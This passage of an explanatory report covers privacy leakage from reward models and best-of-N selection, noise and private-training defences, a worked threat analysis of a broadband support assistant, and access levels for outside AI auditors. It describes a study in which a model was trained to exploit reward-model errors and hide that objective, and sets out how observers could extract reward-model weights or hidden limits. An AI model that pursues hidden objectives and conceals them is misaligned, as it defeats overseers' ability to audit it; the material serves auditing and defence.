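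The paper presents its attack as a simple check, so a better attack might find more. The advantage is also an average, so ten extra correct guesses per 100 could come from slightly better guessing across all the comparisons, or from ten raters whose choices are easy to infer. The results on reward models make an uneven spread more likely.

### What carries over to closed models

Customers of a closed service cannot repeat any of these experiments as they stand. Barbero and colleagues note that their method depends on controlling the markers around each turn, which closed services add themselves. They cite earlier research suggesting that users might be able to imitate the markers, but did not test this. Feng and colleagues needed an earlier version of the model or a closely related one, as did Liu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues write that closed models will require other methods.

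Without token probabilities, a customer cannot tell whether training made a particular long answer twice as likely or half as likely. Counting how often the answer appears doesn't help, because long answers almost never recur word for word. A customer can still learn about general tendencies, such as a preference for long answers, because these show up across many replies.

A closed model may have memorised as much of its training data as an open one, because DPO has the same kind of effect on the weights whether or not the developer releases them. The memorised information is available to staff, to an auditor with access to the weights and to anyone who steals them. How much the largest current models have memorised is unknown. Feng and colleagues tested models with at most seven billion parameters, and larger datasets and fewer passes over the data could reduce memorisation.

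Many services fall between the two cases. A pharmacy chain might train an open-weight model on its customers' preferences and offer the result only through a chat window or an API. An observer who recognises the base model can compute its term in the log-ratio. If the API returns token probabilities, they can also compute the trained model's term for any answer the service writes. If the API also accepts pre-filled answers, they can test their own answers, as long as each next token is among those whose probabilities the service reports. For computing the log-ratio, this access is almost as good as having the weights.

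## Limiting leakage with noise, rounding and withheld fields

A developer cannot take back released weights, but a provider that keeps its model on its own servers can decide what each reply reveals. It can add noise to the reward scores before choosing an answer, round the numbers it returns, or return fewer of them. It can also train the reward model so that no single preference record has much influence on it. These methods protect different information, and most of them reduce accuracy or usefulness.

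### Adding noise before choosing the winner

Best-of-N can expose a rater because a small change in the scores can reverse the order of two answers. Jain and colleagues propose a noisy version called PrivBoN:

1. The software draws N candidates from the base policy, and the reward model scores them.
2. The software adds a separate random number to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ = 2Δ/ε.
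3. It returns the candidate with the highest noisy score.

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the score of any answer to any prompt. The differential privacy parameter is ε, and a smaller ε means more noise. If Δ is 0.1 and the provider wants ε = 1, the noise scale is 0.2. For one request, the pharmacy assistant might add noise of −0.10 to B's score and +0.25 to C's. C would then score 2.95 and B 2.80, so the customer would receive the longer explanation.

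With Gumbel noise, each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to exp(score/σ). PrivBoN is therefore soft best-of-N with λ = 1/σ, except that the provider derives λ from a privacy target. When all four pharmacy answers are candidates and σ is 0.2, B wins 73% of the time and C 27%. The dangerous D wins about once in 20 million requests. A stricter privacy target of ε = 0.1 raises σ to 2, and D then wins 8% of the time. Strong privacy can therefore be unsafe if the provider relies on the reward model to reject dangerous answers.

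Removing one person's data can change exp(score/σ) for the winner by a factor of at most e^(Δ/σ). The formula divides this by the sum over all candidates, which can change by at most the same factor. The winner's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/σ), which equals e^ε, as the privacy guarantee requires.

### Why noise can improve the answers

The highest-scoring of many candidates is often one that the reward model overrates. If 4,096 candidates are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35, the top candidate's score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. If Gumbel noise of scale 0.25 is added to the scores before the winner is picked, the winner's original score will be only about 0.5 points too high on average, because small differences between scores no longer decide the outcome.

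Too much noise also discards useful information. Jain and colleagues derive an upper limit on the reward lost compared with an ideal policy. With very many candidates, it is roughly:

lost reward ≤ σC + E²/σ + √C × E

E is the reward model's typical error. C measures how far the ideal policy departs from the base policy, and equals 1 if they are identical. As the noise increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the best noise scale is σ = E/√C. In the paper's example, E is 0.35, C is 2 and Δ is 0.1, so the best scale is about 0.25 and ε is about 2 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.8.

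Jain and colleagues conclude that privacy protection at any ε above 0.8 adds no further loss of reward in this example, because it requires no more noise than answer quality does. The provider must still add the full amount of noise that answer quality requires. If it aimed for ε = 2 and added only the noise that privacy requires, at a scale of 0.1, the limit on lost reward would rise from about 1.5 points to 1.9.

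The example is weaker evidence than it looks. If true rewards range from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.5 points is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than 1 point. If they range from 0 to 5, the limit is informative, but the theorem requires more than two billion candidates per request. A provider also cannot check whether its own ε is in the free range, because C depends on an unknown ideal policy.

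### PrivITP and the accuracy results

Jain and colleagues' second method, PrivITP, does not need to know C because it separates the protection against over-optimisation from the privacy noise. It first scores a batch of candidates to calculate a cut-off, and adds Gaussian noise to that cut-off. It then draws new candidates one at a time and adds noise to their scores. Candidates whose noisy scores fall below the cut-off are rejected, and the method accepts the others with a probability that rises with the score. The customer receives the first accepted candidate, or an unscored one if the method accepts none.

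The software uses less of the privacy budget when it examines fewer candidates before accepting one. With 256 candidates, PrivITP took 6% to 14% longer than PrivBoN.

The researchers tested both methods with three small language models, four reward models and three sets of questions. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy relative to the base policy, with 4,096 candidates per question.

| Language model | Questions | Reward model | Best-of-N | PrivBoN | PrivITP |
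|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Grade-school mathematics | Oasst, 1.4B | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.8% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Grade-school mathematics | Llama, 3B | +7.6% | +6.9% | +7.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grade-school mathematics | Llama, 3B | +16.7% | +21.5% | +25.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Competition mathematics | Llama, 3B | +20.5% | +7.5% | +14.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | College mathematics and chemistry | Armo | +23.2% | +1.1% | +2.5% |

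PrivITP scored higher than PrivBoN in 35 of the 36 combinations, though often by less than the margin of error. Noise prevented the worst failures of best-of-N, but ordinary best-of-N beat both private methods in 12 combinations, sometimes by a lot.

These results do not show accuracy at a known level of privacy. The researchers chose the noise scale that gave PrivBoN the best accuracy on separate data, then used the same total noise for PrivITP. Converting that scale into ε requires knowing the reward model's sensitivity.

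### How the guarantee depends on the view

PrivBoN's privacy guarantee covers which candidate wins. The proof treats the candidates as fixed, so an observer who also sees the losing candidates learns nothing more about the protected preference records. But if the developer also trained the base policy on those records, the candidates can reveal them, and the guarantee fails even for an observer who sees only the winner.

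Publishing a full ranking can leak more than naming only the winner. Ranking the candidates by their noisy scores is equivalent to choosing a winner, removing it, and repeating with the rest. Each choice has a privacy loss of at most ε, and the last candidate's place is already settled, so the total is at most (N − 1) × ε. No smaller limit holds in every case, because differential privacy covers every possible output, including extremely unlikely ones. For example, if the candidate with by far the highest true score comes last, the probability of each earlier choice can change by nearly the full factor of e^ε.

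Publishing the noisy scores themselves breaks the guarantee. The density of a Gumbel distribution is:

f(x) = (1/σ) × exp(−x/σ − exp(−x/σ))

For negative x, the inner exponential grows very quickly, so large downward errors are extremely rare. An observer who sees one can learn a lot from it. Suppose B's true score is 2.9 with a certain record in the training data and 3.0 without it, and σ is 0.2. A published score of 2.5 is 73 times as likely with the record as without it. For a published score of 2.3, the factor is about 280,000, and it grows without limit as the score falls, so no finite ε covers this view. A looser definition of differential privacy that tolerates rare failures could cover it, because a score of 2.3 or lower would appear only about twice in a billion requests.

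A provider that wants to publish scores can add Laplace noise instead. The density of Laplace noise with scale σ falls exponentially at the same rate on both sides of its peak, so a shift of Δ changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^(Δ/σ). With σ = 2Δ/ε, each published score adds at most ε/2 to the total privacy loss.

The table applies these rules to one request with N = 8 and ε = 1. The last column shows how much one person's data can change the probability of what the observer sees.

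| What the observer sees | Privacy cost (ε) | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | factor of 2.7 |
| Candidates and winner | 1 | factor of 2.7 |
| Candidates and noisy ranking | up to 7 | factor of about 1,100 |
| Candidates and scores with Gumbel noise | no finite value | no limit |
| Candidates and scores with Laplace noise of the same scale | up to 4 | factor of about 55 |
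| Candidates and raw scores | no protection | no limit |

A provider could keep the privacy loss of the Gumbel ranking at 1 by using seven times as much noise, but the ranking would be less useful. When B and D are both candidates, the odds that B ranks above D would fall from about 15 million to one to about 11 to one.

More detailed feedback also needs more noise when developers collect preferences. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies raters who do not trust the developer and add noise before sending their judgments. For a list of eight answers, the paper's sensitivity figures are 64 for scores, 14 for a ranking and 2 for labels that mark each answer good or bad. In its method, the rater's device uses the full ranking to decide where to place the noise but sends only the labels. Most errors then affect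 answers near the middle of the ranking, where a wrong label does the least harm.

### The unmeasured sensitivity

All the figures in the table depend on Δ. Jain and colleagues assume a value of 0.1 in their example. Measuring the sensitivity of a neural reward model would mean retraining it without each person's data in turn and finding the largest change in score across every possible prompt and answer. Testing a sample of records would give only a lower limit.

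The true value could be much larger than 0.1. In the earlier memorisation example, training on a comparison raised the predicted probability of the rater's choice from 20% to 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores moved by 4.3 points, so at least one score moved by about 2.2. With a noise scale of 0.2, the real ε for that record could be as high as 22 per request.

A provider can guarantee a value for Δ by restricting the scores to a fixed range, since no record can then move a score by more than the width of that range. But with a range of five points and ε = 1, the noise scale would be 10, and B would beat D only 58% of the time. To guarantee a smaller value, the provider would have to control how the reward model learns.

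### How the cost adds up over many requests

Jain and colleagues' limit on what an adversary can learn about any preference holds for a single reply, or for a service that stops once it has used up a fixed privacy budget. It does not hold for a service that keeps answering at ε = 1 per request, because each request uses part of the budget. The paper explains this in a later section, but its introduction describes the limit as holding "regardless of query budget".

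Suppose B and C compete in every request, and one person's data widens the gap between their scores from zero to 0.2. With a noise scale of 0.2, B's share of the wins rises from 50% to 73%. By Wald's approximation, an observer who knows both percentages can tell which one applies, with a 1% error rate, after about 40 replies.

The noise can expose records that ordinary best-of-N would hide. If adding the data widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.4, best-of-N still picks B every time. Under PrivBoN, B's share rises from 73% to 88%, which an observer can detect after about 60 replies. PrivBoN therefore reveals less about the few records that would have reversed an order, but it reveals a little about many others.

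PrivITP's test over many requests used a total privacy budget of ε = 50. Counting each request's actual privacy loss instead of the worst-case loss let the service answer about three times as many questions. But the guarantee is practically worthless by the time the budget runs out. A total of 50 allows one person's data to change the probability of what an observer sees by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Someone who initially gave a record a one-in-a-billion chance of being in the training data could become almost certain that it was.

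Customers can pool their replies, so the privacy budget has to cover the whole service. If each request uses ε = 1 and the losses are simply added, a total budget of 10 would last for ten requests. More precise accounting can allow more requests, but a busy service would still use up the budget quickly. Once it runs out, the provider could return candidates at random without scoring them, which reveals nothing about the reward model's data but gives up the benefit of selection.

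PrivBoN also does little to protect the reward model from a competitor. The noise that protects raters can make the reward model easier to copy because PrivBoN, like any soft best-of-N, reveals the gaps between scores to an observer who sees the candidates and winners and knows σ.

### Training the reward model privately

The provider avoids this accumulating privacy loss if it adds the noise during training. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole comparison, including the prompt and both answers, because a prompt may describe someone's illness or finances. Each training step calculates how each comparison would change the reward model, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the average. The limit caps each comparison's influence on the step, so the method does not need to assume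 how much one comparison can change the finished scores.

Differential privacy also covers anything that someone computes from a protected result without returning to the original data. Cho and Sun use this property to show that selecting answers with a privately trained reward model causes no further privacy loss. The same is true of releasing its rankings, raw scores or weights. If the reward model was trained with ε = 1, the guarantee is still ε = 1 after a million requests.

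This protection makes the reward model less accurate. The researchers trained one on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and tested it on 8,000 others. They kept a 2-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained only a final layer that turns that model's internal representation into a score.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
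| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a method gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, so guessing would give 50%. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first uses reward scores and the other two use the probabilities that the trained language model gives each answer.

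Even 59.7% is modest, but the privacy noise may not be the main reason. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers weakened the privacy guarantee by raising ε from 0.5 to 2, and they suspect that training only the final layer limited accuracy. Their theory also suggests that noise is not the main limit. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the extra error from privacy falls below the ordinary statistical error once there are more than roughly 1/ε² comparisons, which is only four at ε = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

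Private reward training does not protect records that the developer also used to train the base policy. The developer could train that policy with the private version of DPO from *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, which protects only which answer the rater preferred and so needs less randomness than a method that also protects the text. Reversing a preference changes the training update along a single direction, determined by the prompt and the two answers. The method therefore randomly rescales each comparison's contribution along that direction and adds no noise in the others. The paper applies it to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

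If the reward model and the base policy are trained on the same comparisons, their privacy losses add up. If each is trained on a separate half of the data, only the larger loss applies, but each has less data. The combined guarantee would cover only the preferences, because the private version of DPO does not protect the text.

### Rounding that keeps decisions the same

None of these methods protects hidden instructions or a customer's private file, because the model reads them while answering. To protect those, the provider has to change what it returns. Simple rounding of the returned numbers can help, but it may also change the decisions customers base on them.

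*TUPLE-Bench* tests a form of rounding that avoids this. It uses 18 fixed decision rules, which combine the three decisions from the earlier audit with six sets of costs. For each reply, the software works out what every rule would do, including after each possible result of an extra check. It then goes through a list of standard replies, starting with those whose probabilities are closest to equal, and returns the first one that keeps the category and leads to the same actions under all 18 rules. If there is none, it returns the original reply.

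In the courier example, a probability of 97% pointed to a drug interaction and 80% to a doubtful prescription. If every rule treats replies with these two probabilities alike, the software replaces both with the same standard reply, so a courier can no longer use the probability to tell the reasons apart.

The table shows how often a decoder identified the hidden cause on three models. Guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers trained new decoders for each method and gave them full information about the workflow-preserving method.

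| Treatment of the reply | TypeSafe | OpenJev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 62.15% | 76.39% |
| Probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth | 66.32% | 59.03% | 67.36% |
| Random noise added to the probabilities | 61.69% | 57.29% | 62.27% |
| Workflow-preserving rounding | 58.68% | 51.04% | 51.74% |

Workflow-preserving rounding reduced the success rate by 10.07 to 24.65 percentage points. With 288 test cases, the remaining rate for OpenJev and Clef was indistinguishable from guessing. The software had to return the original reply in two cases (0.69%) for TypeSafe and in none for the other two models.

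The researchers also tried smoothing the probabilities by taking their square roots and rescaling them. This gave no real protection, because anyone who knows the formula can reverse it.

By design, the cost of all 18 rules stayed exactly the same. The method doesn't guarantee this for a customer with a different rule, and the standard probabilities no longer accurately estimate how likely each category is. The method also has no formal privacy guarantee. If a drug interaction always leads to a review and a doubtful prescription never does, the method must preserve that difference, so a courier can still infer the reason.

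### What withholding a field costs

Withholding a field is the simplest protection because a withheld field reveals nothing. But honest customers lose the field too, and in *TUPLE-Bench* this raised the average cost of every decision. With the full output, a TypeSafe customer could handle 94.8% of cases without paying for a review, compared with 87.9% with the category alone. Withholding the numbers would therefore send about 70 more cases per 1,000 to review.

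How much customers lose by seeing only the category depends on the decision they are making. When they could buy a cheap extra check, the category alone was good enough for six of the nine models. "Good enough" means that the average cost rose by at most 0.1 on a scale where a wrong action costs 10. For the other two decisions, the category alone was not good enough for any model. A provider that knows how its customers use the numbers can decide case by case whether to return them, or it can return only the recommended action. A yes-or-no recommendation reveals at most one bit per request, but customers then have to trust the provider's judgement of their costs.

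For best-of-N, the rejected candidates are worth sharing with testers, who need them to find faults in the base policy. Under PrivBoN, sharing them adds nothing to the raters' privacy loss, provided that the base policy was never trained on the raters' data. Showing them to every customer would be harder to justify, because the selection is meant to protect customers from the dangerous answers.

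## Using access levels to analyse a deployed system

Most services have several kinds of user with different views, so no single field or limit is right for all of them. The choice is easier if the provider starts from what it wants to protect. The following steps work for any deployed AI system:

1. Name the secrets and who must not learn each one.
2. List what each party receives in reply to a request, what it may ask and how often.
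3. Work out the richest view each party could assemble, including from logs, debug fields, extra accounts and anything that staff send out by hand.
4. Estimate how much one request can reveal about each secret. Use the most revealing request that the party could send.
5. Multiply by the number of requests the party can make.
6. Decide which field or limit to change, and check what honest users would lose.

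The estimate in step 4 must be an upper limit for a small total in step 5 to prove that the secret is safe. Experimental estimates usually are not upper limits. A large total is a warning, but it does not prove that anyone can learn the secret.

### A support assistant with four observers

Suppose a broadband company runs a support assistant. For each message, the base policy writes eight candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the software picks the highest-scoring one. An output filter replaces any forbidden answer with a stock apology. The company trained the reward model on 20,000 comparisons by 60 members of its support staff. It used neither the comparisons nor the reward model to train the base policy.

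The company wants to keep three things secret. It promised its staff that nobody outside the project would learn which answers they chose. It does not want a competitor to copy the reward model. It also wants to hide the largest credit the assistant may offer an unhappy customer, a whole number of pounds from 1 to 100 that appears in the hidden instructions.

| Observer | What they see | What they may ask |
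|---|---|---|
| Customer | Final answer | 50 messages a day |
| Business customer | Final answer and a debug field with all eight scores | 10,000 requests a day |
| Auditor | Candidates, scores, filter decisions, hidden instructions and staff comparisons | 5,000 requests in total, including answers of their own for scoring |
| Holder of leaked logs | Full records of last week's 200,000 requests | Nothing |

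The system's exposure looks worse after the third step. A customer can open more accounts, and a fraudster might have 1,000. The debug field shows only numbers, but when a business customer reports a fault, the company's engineers email back the full record of the request, including all eight candidates.

The leaked logs also include the choices staff made in last week's comparisons, with their employee numbers, because the same software collects both requests and comparisons. Each record also has a copy of the hidden instructions, including the credit limit. Anyone with the file can read both secrets, so a company should search for such copies before it calculates anything.

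For simplicity, assume that the reward model is the earlier example with 1,000 weights, which take 10,000 bits to identify. Eight 16-bit scores provide at most 128 bits per request, and the identity of the winner provides at most 3. The 3-bit limit also applies to a customer who sees only the final answer, because that answer can be worked out from the candidates and the identity of the winner.

| Observer | Most bits per request | Requests | Most bits in total |
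|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | 3 | 50 a day | 150 a day |
| 1,000 pooled accounts | 3 | 50,000 a day | 150,000 a day |
| Business customer | 128 | 10,000 a day | 1.28 million a day |
| Auditor | 128 | 5,000 | 640,000 |
| Holder of leaked logs | 128 | 200,000 | 25.6 million |

One customer would need at least 67 days to identify the weights, and in practice far longer. The other totals are above 10,000 bits, so they guarantee nothing. A simple method also works for the business customer. The highest of the eight scores belongs to the answer the customer received, so each request gives one equation in the weights. A thousand suitable answers are enough, which is a tenth of one day's allowance. Each record the engineers email gives eight equations instead of one.

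How much an observer learns about the credit limit depends more on the question asked than on the level of access. A reply about a slow connection reveals almost nothing about the limit. But a customer who asks for a £50 credit and gets an honest yes or no learns which half of the range the limit is in, and can find the exact figure with seven such questions. An average over ordinary messages would miss this leak.

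### Choosing what to change

Business customers use the debug field to pass weak answers to a person, and a yes-or-no flag showing whether the top score is low would be enough for that. The flag and the final answer together would reveal at most 4 bits per request, which would raise the minimum number of requests from 79 to 2,500. The customer would also no longer have equations to solve.

That minimum is still only a quarter of the daily allowance. To guarantee that the reward model stays secret for even a month, the company would have to limit requests to 83 a day, which would make the service useless to a business. It will have to rely on contracts and monitoring for unusual traffic, and accept that a determined customer may eventually copy many of the assistant's preferences.

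Keeping logs for a shorter time would not protect the reward model either. The service handles about 1,200 requests an hour, and 125 records with candidates and scores are enough to solve for the weights, so even the last seven minutes of logs would reveal them. The company should leave the scores out of the logs or encrypt them separately. It can also replace the copied instructions with a version number, and store the staff comparisons elsewhere without employee numbers. Customers would not notice these changes, but engineers would find faults harder to trace.

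The scores can still reveal something about the staff's choices after the names are removed. Adding noise at selection time would not suit this service, because a single business customer would use up the privacy budget almost at once. Training the reward model privately looks better, since the guarantee holds for every view and any number of requests. However, each staff member contributed about 333 comparisons, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per comparison could weaken to ε = 333 per person, which is no protection. The company would have to protect each person's whole contribution, and with only 60 people, the necessary noise might ruin the reward model. It may be more honest to tell the staff that their choices could leak.

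For the credit limit, the company could let separate software make the decision and give each household one decision a month, but seven households could still pool their results. A sensible company would treat the limit as public and make sure it can afford the credits.

### Should the company keep its design secret?

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond ciphers. For the broadband company, it means assuming that every observer knows about the eight candidates, the reward model and the filter.

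This is reasonable to assume because employees change jobs and outsiders can infer a lot, as Carlini and colleagues did when they measured the hidden dimensions of commercial models. Openness also helps the company. An outside engineer who read a description of the debug field could have pointed out in an afternoon that it exposes the reward model.

People usually reply that the preference data and scores in an alignment pipeline are themselves the secrets, and that publishing them would harm the staff and help competitors, whatever it did for security. They are right, and this is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which has always allowed for a secret key.

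But a reward model is a poor substitute for a cipher key. A cipher key is random, its owner can replace it in seconds, and a good cipher's output reveals practically nothing about it. A reward model is useful only if it influences the answers, so the answers always reveal something about it. To replace it, the company would have to collect new judgements, and if the same staff supplied them, the new model would have much the same preferences as the old one. Staff also cannot take back choices that have leaked. The company is therefore entitled to keep the reward model secret, but nobody's safety should depend on that secrecy. The filter, for example, has to work even against someone with a perfect copy of the reward model.

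It is harder to decide who should have access to the filter's own rules. They are part of the design, so by Kerckhoffs's principle the company should assume that attackers know them. Yet McKenzie and colleagues found that merely revealing which component refused a request can weaken a layered safeguard. The company can keep the rules private, which may delay attackers, but test the filter against people who know them so that it doesn't rely on secrecy.

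### Why auditors need what attackers should not have

Suppose the auditor wants to know why the assistant rarely tells customers about their right to cancel. The base policy mentions this right in half of its candidates, but the reward model ranks every such candidate below the others. Customers therefore see it only when all eight candidates mention it, which happens in one reply out of 256. An auditor who saw only the replies could not tell whether the base policy, the hidden instructions or the reward model was responsible.

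An auditor who sees the candidate answers can rule out the base policy and the instructions as the cause after a few requests. To test the reward model, the auditor can delete the sentence about cancelling from 200 answers and submit both versions of each for scoring. To find out where the reward model's preference came from, the auditor needs the staff comparisons and probably needs to talk to the staff, who may have had a target for preventing cancellations.

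A competitor would want the same access, because scoring answers of its own choice is one of the most efficient ways to copy a reward model, and the staff comparisons are the secret that the company promised to protect. The company would break that promise by showing them to everyone, but withholding all of this access would also hide the fault.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access, and they publish their evidence and conclusions.

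An auditor's access differs from an attacker's mainly in the controls around it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists controls already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, records of every file opened and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. An evaluator can also work through an interface that runs tests on a model's internals without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risk, but they also mention that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another, which no interface can prevent.

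### Anthropic's auditing game

A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how much the extra access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it does not belong there. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to admit to this objective when questioned.

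The teams knew nothing about the objective. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. The first three teams received the weights and samples of the training data, while the fourth could only send requests through an API. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these supposed errors.

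| Team | What the team had | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | API only | at least 14 | at least 70 | no |

Sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A single researcher on the first team used one to look for features related to worrying behaviour and found the invented documents within 90 minutes. These made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main sample, or 0.01%.

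The third team had the model's weights but never used them. Its members wrote the opening words of the model's answers, sampled hundreds of continuations and noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They were about to search the data for these terms when they found one of the invented documents through another search, for two fictional people named in a training example. The document mentioned a different person with one of those names. Marks and colleagues regard this match as an accident of the set-up, but believe the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

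The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, never found the cause of the behaviour and identified fewer than 15% of the 52 habits. They came close at times. For instance, when they asked the model to rate its own tendency to flatter, its ratings averaged 8.5 out of 10. But they could not rule out that Anthropic had trained each odd habit directly. Access to the training data would have let the team rule out many such explanations.

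The fourth team could have got the information from the model, which describes the invented Oxford study and can list all 52 errors when asked about it directly. But the team did not know to ask about it. For this secret, the training data were useful mainly because they showed the other teams which question to ask.

The game is weak evidence about how much each kind of access contributes. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background as well as in access. The invented documents also stated the crucial facts outright, which made the data unusually helpful. A real model might pick up a bad objective from thousands of examples that each look harmless. But Anthropic had trained the model not to reveal its objective, which made the fourth team's task harder than some real audits would be.

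Even so, the third team's success is a reason to doubt that the weights are what auditors need most. In a later test, Marks and colleagues found that the first team could have used a simple search for texts with similar meanings instead of the sparse autoencoder. The broadband company's auditor may likewise learn more from the staff comparisons than from the reward model's parameters.

### Access levels proposed for outside evaluators

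The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access in January 2026 to fill this gap. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and matched each one to a standard in the code.

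| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: requests and outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step changes, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

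"Information" includes the training data, the results of internal tests and details of the safeguards. The paper treats time as a separate part of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 working days. According to the paper, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short deadline limits an auditor much as a rate limit does an attacker, by reducing the number of requests they can make.

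The levels are convenient for contracts, but they combine things that can vary separately. The third team in the auditing game combined black-box requests, as in AL1, with the kind of training data that belongs in AL3. None of Charnock and colleagues' levels describes this combination, though their three separate scales can. The levels also don't rank types of access by how much they reveal. Black-box access in their sense sometimes includes reasoning traces, and in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, traces saved an observer more queries than logits did, even though logits would count as grey-box access.

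A contract for the broadband company's auditor should therefore list the fields as well as the access level, because "AL2" alone would not specify whether the auditor can see losing candidates or submit answers for scoring.

### What the accord's auditors will be able to see

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI) on September 29, 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks this monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

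The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The reported terms do not specify whether an auditor will see weights, training data, reward scores or only the finished model. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

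For now, each company negotiates access with its own evaluators. Two of the six have published terms. In October, Anthropic announced that several staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now had "employee-like access". The announcement also mentioned the accord. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents these pilot assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The table shows the terms for the first three groups at OpenAI and for METR's team at Anthropic.

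| Evaluator and company | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information from reports, such as customer data and model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
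| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, flagged behaviour and some researchers | To publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected internal tests and many transcripts | No published results about internal-only models |

The details for Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The article also says that the METR team has six members, that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, and that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

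All four arrangements give evaluators far more than the fourth team had in the auditing game. Several include training data or records from training, which helped the successful teams most. Because "training data" is a broad term, evaluators who want to trace a fault to its source, as the broadband company's auditor did, should check that the data they receive includes the preference comparisons and the reward model's scores.

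OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised the pilots' narrow scope, saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

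EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the narrower scope could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledged the lack of standards. One proposal, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), recommends continuous assessments with employee-like access and detailed public reports at least every three months. It has the same lead author as the work that set out the three access levels.

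Until there is a standard, readers of an audit need to know what the auditor could see. A report that found no hidden objective would mean little if the auditor had only the fourth team's access. Two of OpenAI's evaluators have secured the right to publish this information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce will publish which further access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.
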